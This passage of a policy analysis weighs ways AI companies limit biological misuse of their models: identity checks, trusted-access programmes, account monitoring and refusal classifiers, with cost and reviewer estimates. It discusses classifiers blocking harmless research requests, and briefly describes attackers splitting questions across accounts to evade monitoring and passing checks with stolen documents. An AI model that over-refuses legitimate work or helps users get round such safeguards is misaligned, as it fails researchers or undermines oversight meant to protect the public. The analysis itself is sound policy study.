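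The share of users who would have to prove their identity is a better measure of the friction this second use would cause than Wybitul's 0.85% of queries, because each user needs to do it only once. In the earlier example, that share was 0.85% if a few people asked all the questions, and about 57% if the questions were spread at random. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per person, so on a service with 1.2 billion users the total could be up to about $20 million in the first case or $1.4 billion in the second. In the second case, hundreds of millions of people would have to show an identity document, many of them because they had once asked about an infection.

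The proposal also depends on classifiers that can sort answers into detailed categories of risk, which nobody has tested for this purpose. Some dangerous knowledge may be hard to separate from what harmless work requires. Wybitul recognises that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. He suggests approving these researchers manually in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people can pass identity checks with stolen documents, and that some legitimate users need to stay anonymous.

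Even a genuine certificate shows only that someone is trained to handle dangerous material, and is little guide to their aims. The suspect in the anthrax letters case would probably have qualified for one. A company that gives verified scientists more help is helping the people who could do the most with it, including the rare one who means harm. The company does know who they are and can investigate afterwards, which may deter some people but would do little to stop someone who doesn't care about getting caught.

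### What trusted access looks like in practice

Companies' current programmes mostly check organisations. Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024 it planned to judge applicants on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for biology, and requires them to describe themselves and their planned work. For its special access programme, OpenAI considers only selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, and examines their governance, biosafety and security.

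OpenAI also has a separate model for life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the organisations the company is working with. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026 and offered a workspace to those without an Enterprise account. University laboratories in the United States can apply through an academic plan described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The plan does not cover universities elsewhere, so researchers there need an organisation that qualifies another way.

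Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research. In September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use the model. Anthropic says it wants to add more partners in the US and abroad quickly, but until then other biologists have to use less capable models. *Expanding support for scientists*, which Anthropic published in late August, offers heads of academic and non-profit laboratories a plan for their teams, but those working in biology and chemistry are still limited to Opus.

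These conditions favour large companies and well-known universities. A retired virologist, a student without a laboratory, a new company with three employees or a hospital researcher in a country that the programme doesn't yet cover may have an equally good reason to ask, but the programmes leave them out because they are harder to check. Access through an organisation can also be too generous, because a programme can approve an institution while knowing little about each person who works there. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI limits this problem by giving access only to approved users within an organisation.

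Governments may impose cruder rules about users, and if a company can't enforce such a rule in time, everyone loses access to the model. SecureBio describes a case after Fable 5's release, when officials feared that people could get round the model's safeguards and use it in cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company took it offline worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to bring them back.

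SecureBio would prefer a national standard that keeps advanced biology away from unverified users by default. This would give researchers one set of rules instead of a different set for each company, and an independent researcher might have to pass only one check. But a scientist whom one company unfairly turned away might no longer be able to try another with different rules.

### Watching what accounts do

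A company can also let people use a model without credentials and look for suspicious behaviour over time. According to Teran, OpenAI's misuse research found that making a biological weapon would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. OpenAI therefore sorts biological content into three levels. It blocks requests with no legitimate purpose, usually gives only general replies to those that could be dangerous or scientific, and answers basic questions. Automated systems and human experts also check for patterns across conversations. OpenAI can suspend an account and, in extreme cases, contact the police.

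Monitoring requires stored conversations, classifiers that can follow a project over time, and enough trained people to review what the classifiers flag. It turns nobody away at the start, so it is fairer to students and independent researchers than an application form. But it subjects everyone to some surveillance, and a researcher whose work looks suspicious may lose an account without having done anything wrong.

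An attacker can spread questions across several accounts so that no single account shows the whole project. In response to Anthropic's view that long contact with a model is more dangerous than a single exchange, Thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single good answer could solve one of them. Monitoring would then come too late. In several of its September case studies, Anthropic closed accounts only after Claude had done much of the work.

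Some of the most capable users also have good reasons to refuse monitoring. A drug company may not want an AI provider to store questions about an unannounced medicine. To address this, Anthropic plans to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage and, by default, does any human review itself. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect and respond to misuse. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but if the person misusing the model runs the laboratory, the reviewers may be that person's employees.

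### Matching the evidence to the decision

Ratings of models and data about users are useful for different decisions.

| Decision | Evidence a company needs | Why other evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model, and whether to publish its weights | Tests of what it can do without safeguards | There are no users to count yet, and published weights can't be withdrawn |
| How well to protect the weights | The same tests, and who might try to steal them | A thief does not appear in the usage log |
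| Which requests to refuse | What different kinds of user ask, and how often the classifier stops harmless work | A capability test can't show how many vaccine researchers a block affects |
| When to ask for credentials | How many people ask about each topic, and how many could prove their profession | A share of conversations can't show how many people would need a check |
| How many reviewers to hire | How many accounts the classifiers flag, and how long each takes to read | A highly capable model may produce few flags or many |

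A company can't make the last three decisions from user data alone, because it also has to know which topics are dangerous. There is little reason to restrict a subject, however many people ask about it, if tests show that the model adds nothing to what textbooks offer. But if tests show that the model could help someone start an epidemic, the company has a reason to restrict the subject even before anyone asks. User data then help it decide whether to refuse everyone, check credentials or monitor accounts.

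The most useful figure for the refusal settings would be the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks for each kind of user, such as patients, students, clinicians and researchers. A company could recruit volunteers from each group and ask experts to label a sample of their requests. If the classifier blocked 0.2% of patients' harmless requests and 60% of virologists', the company would know that giving virologists a way to prove who they were mattered more than another small improvement for patients.

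Verification can also reduce the number of reviewers needed. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 120,000 of 1.2 billion users, and about 27 reviewers could read all their accounts in a year. If 90% of the flagged accounts belonged to scientists who could verify themselves, 12,000 would remain, and three reviewers could read them. The other 108,000 would still need some review, because a trained biologist with harmful aims would be among them. Reading a random tenth of these verified accounts would take two or three more reviewers, for a total of five or six instead of 27. Scientists would then have reason to expect occasional checks, but a single dangerous scientist would still have a 90% chance of escaping review that year.
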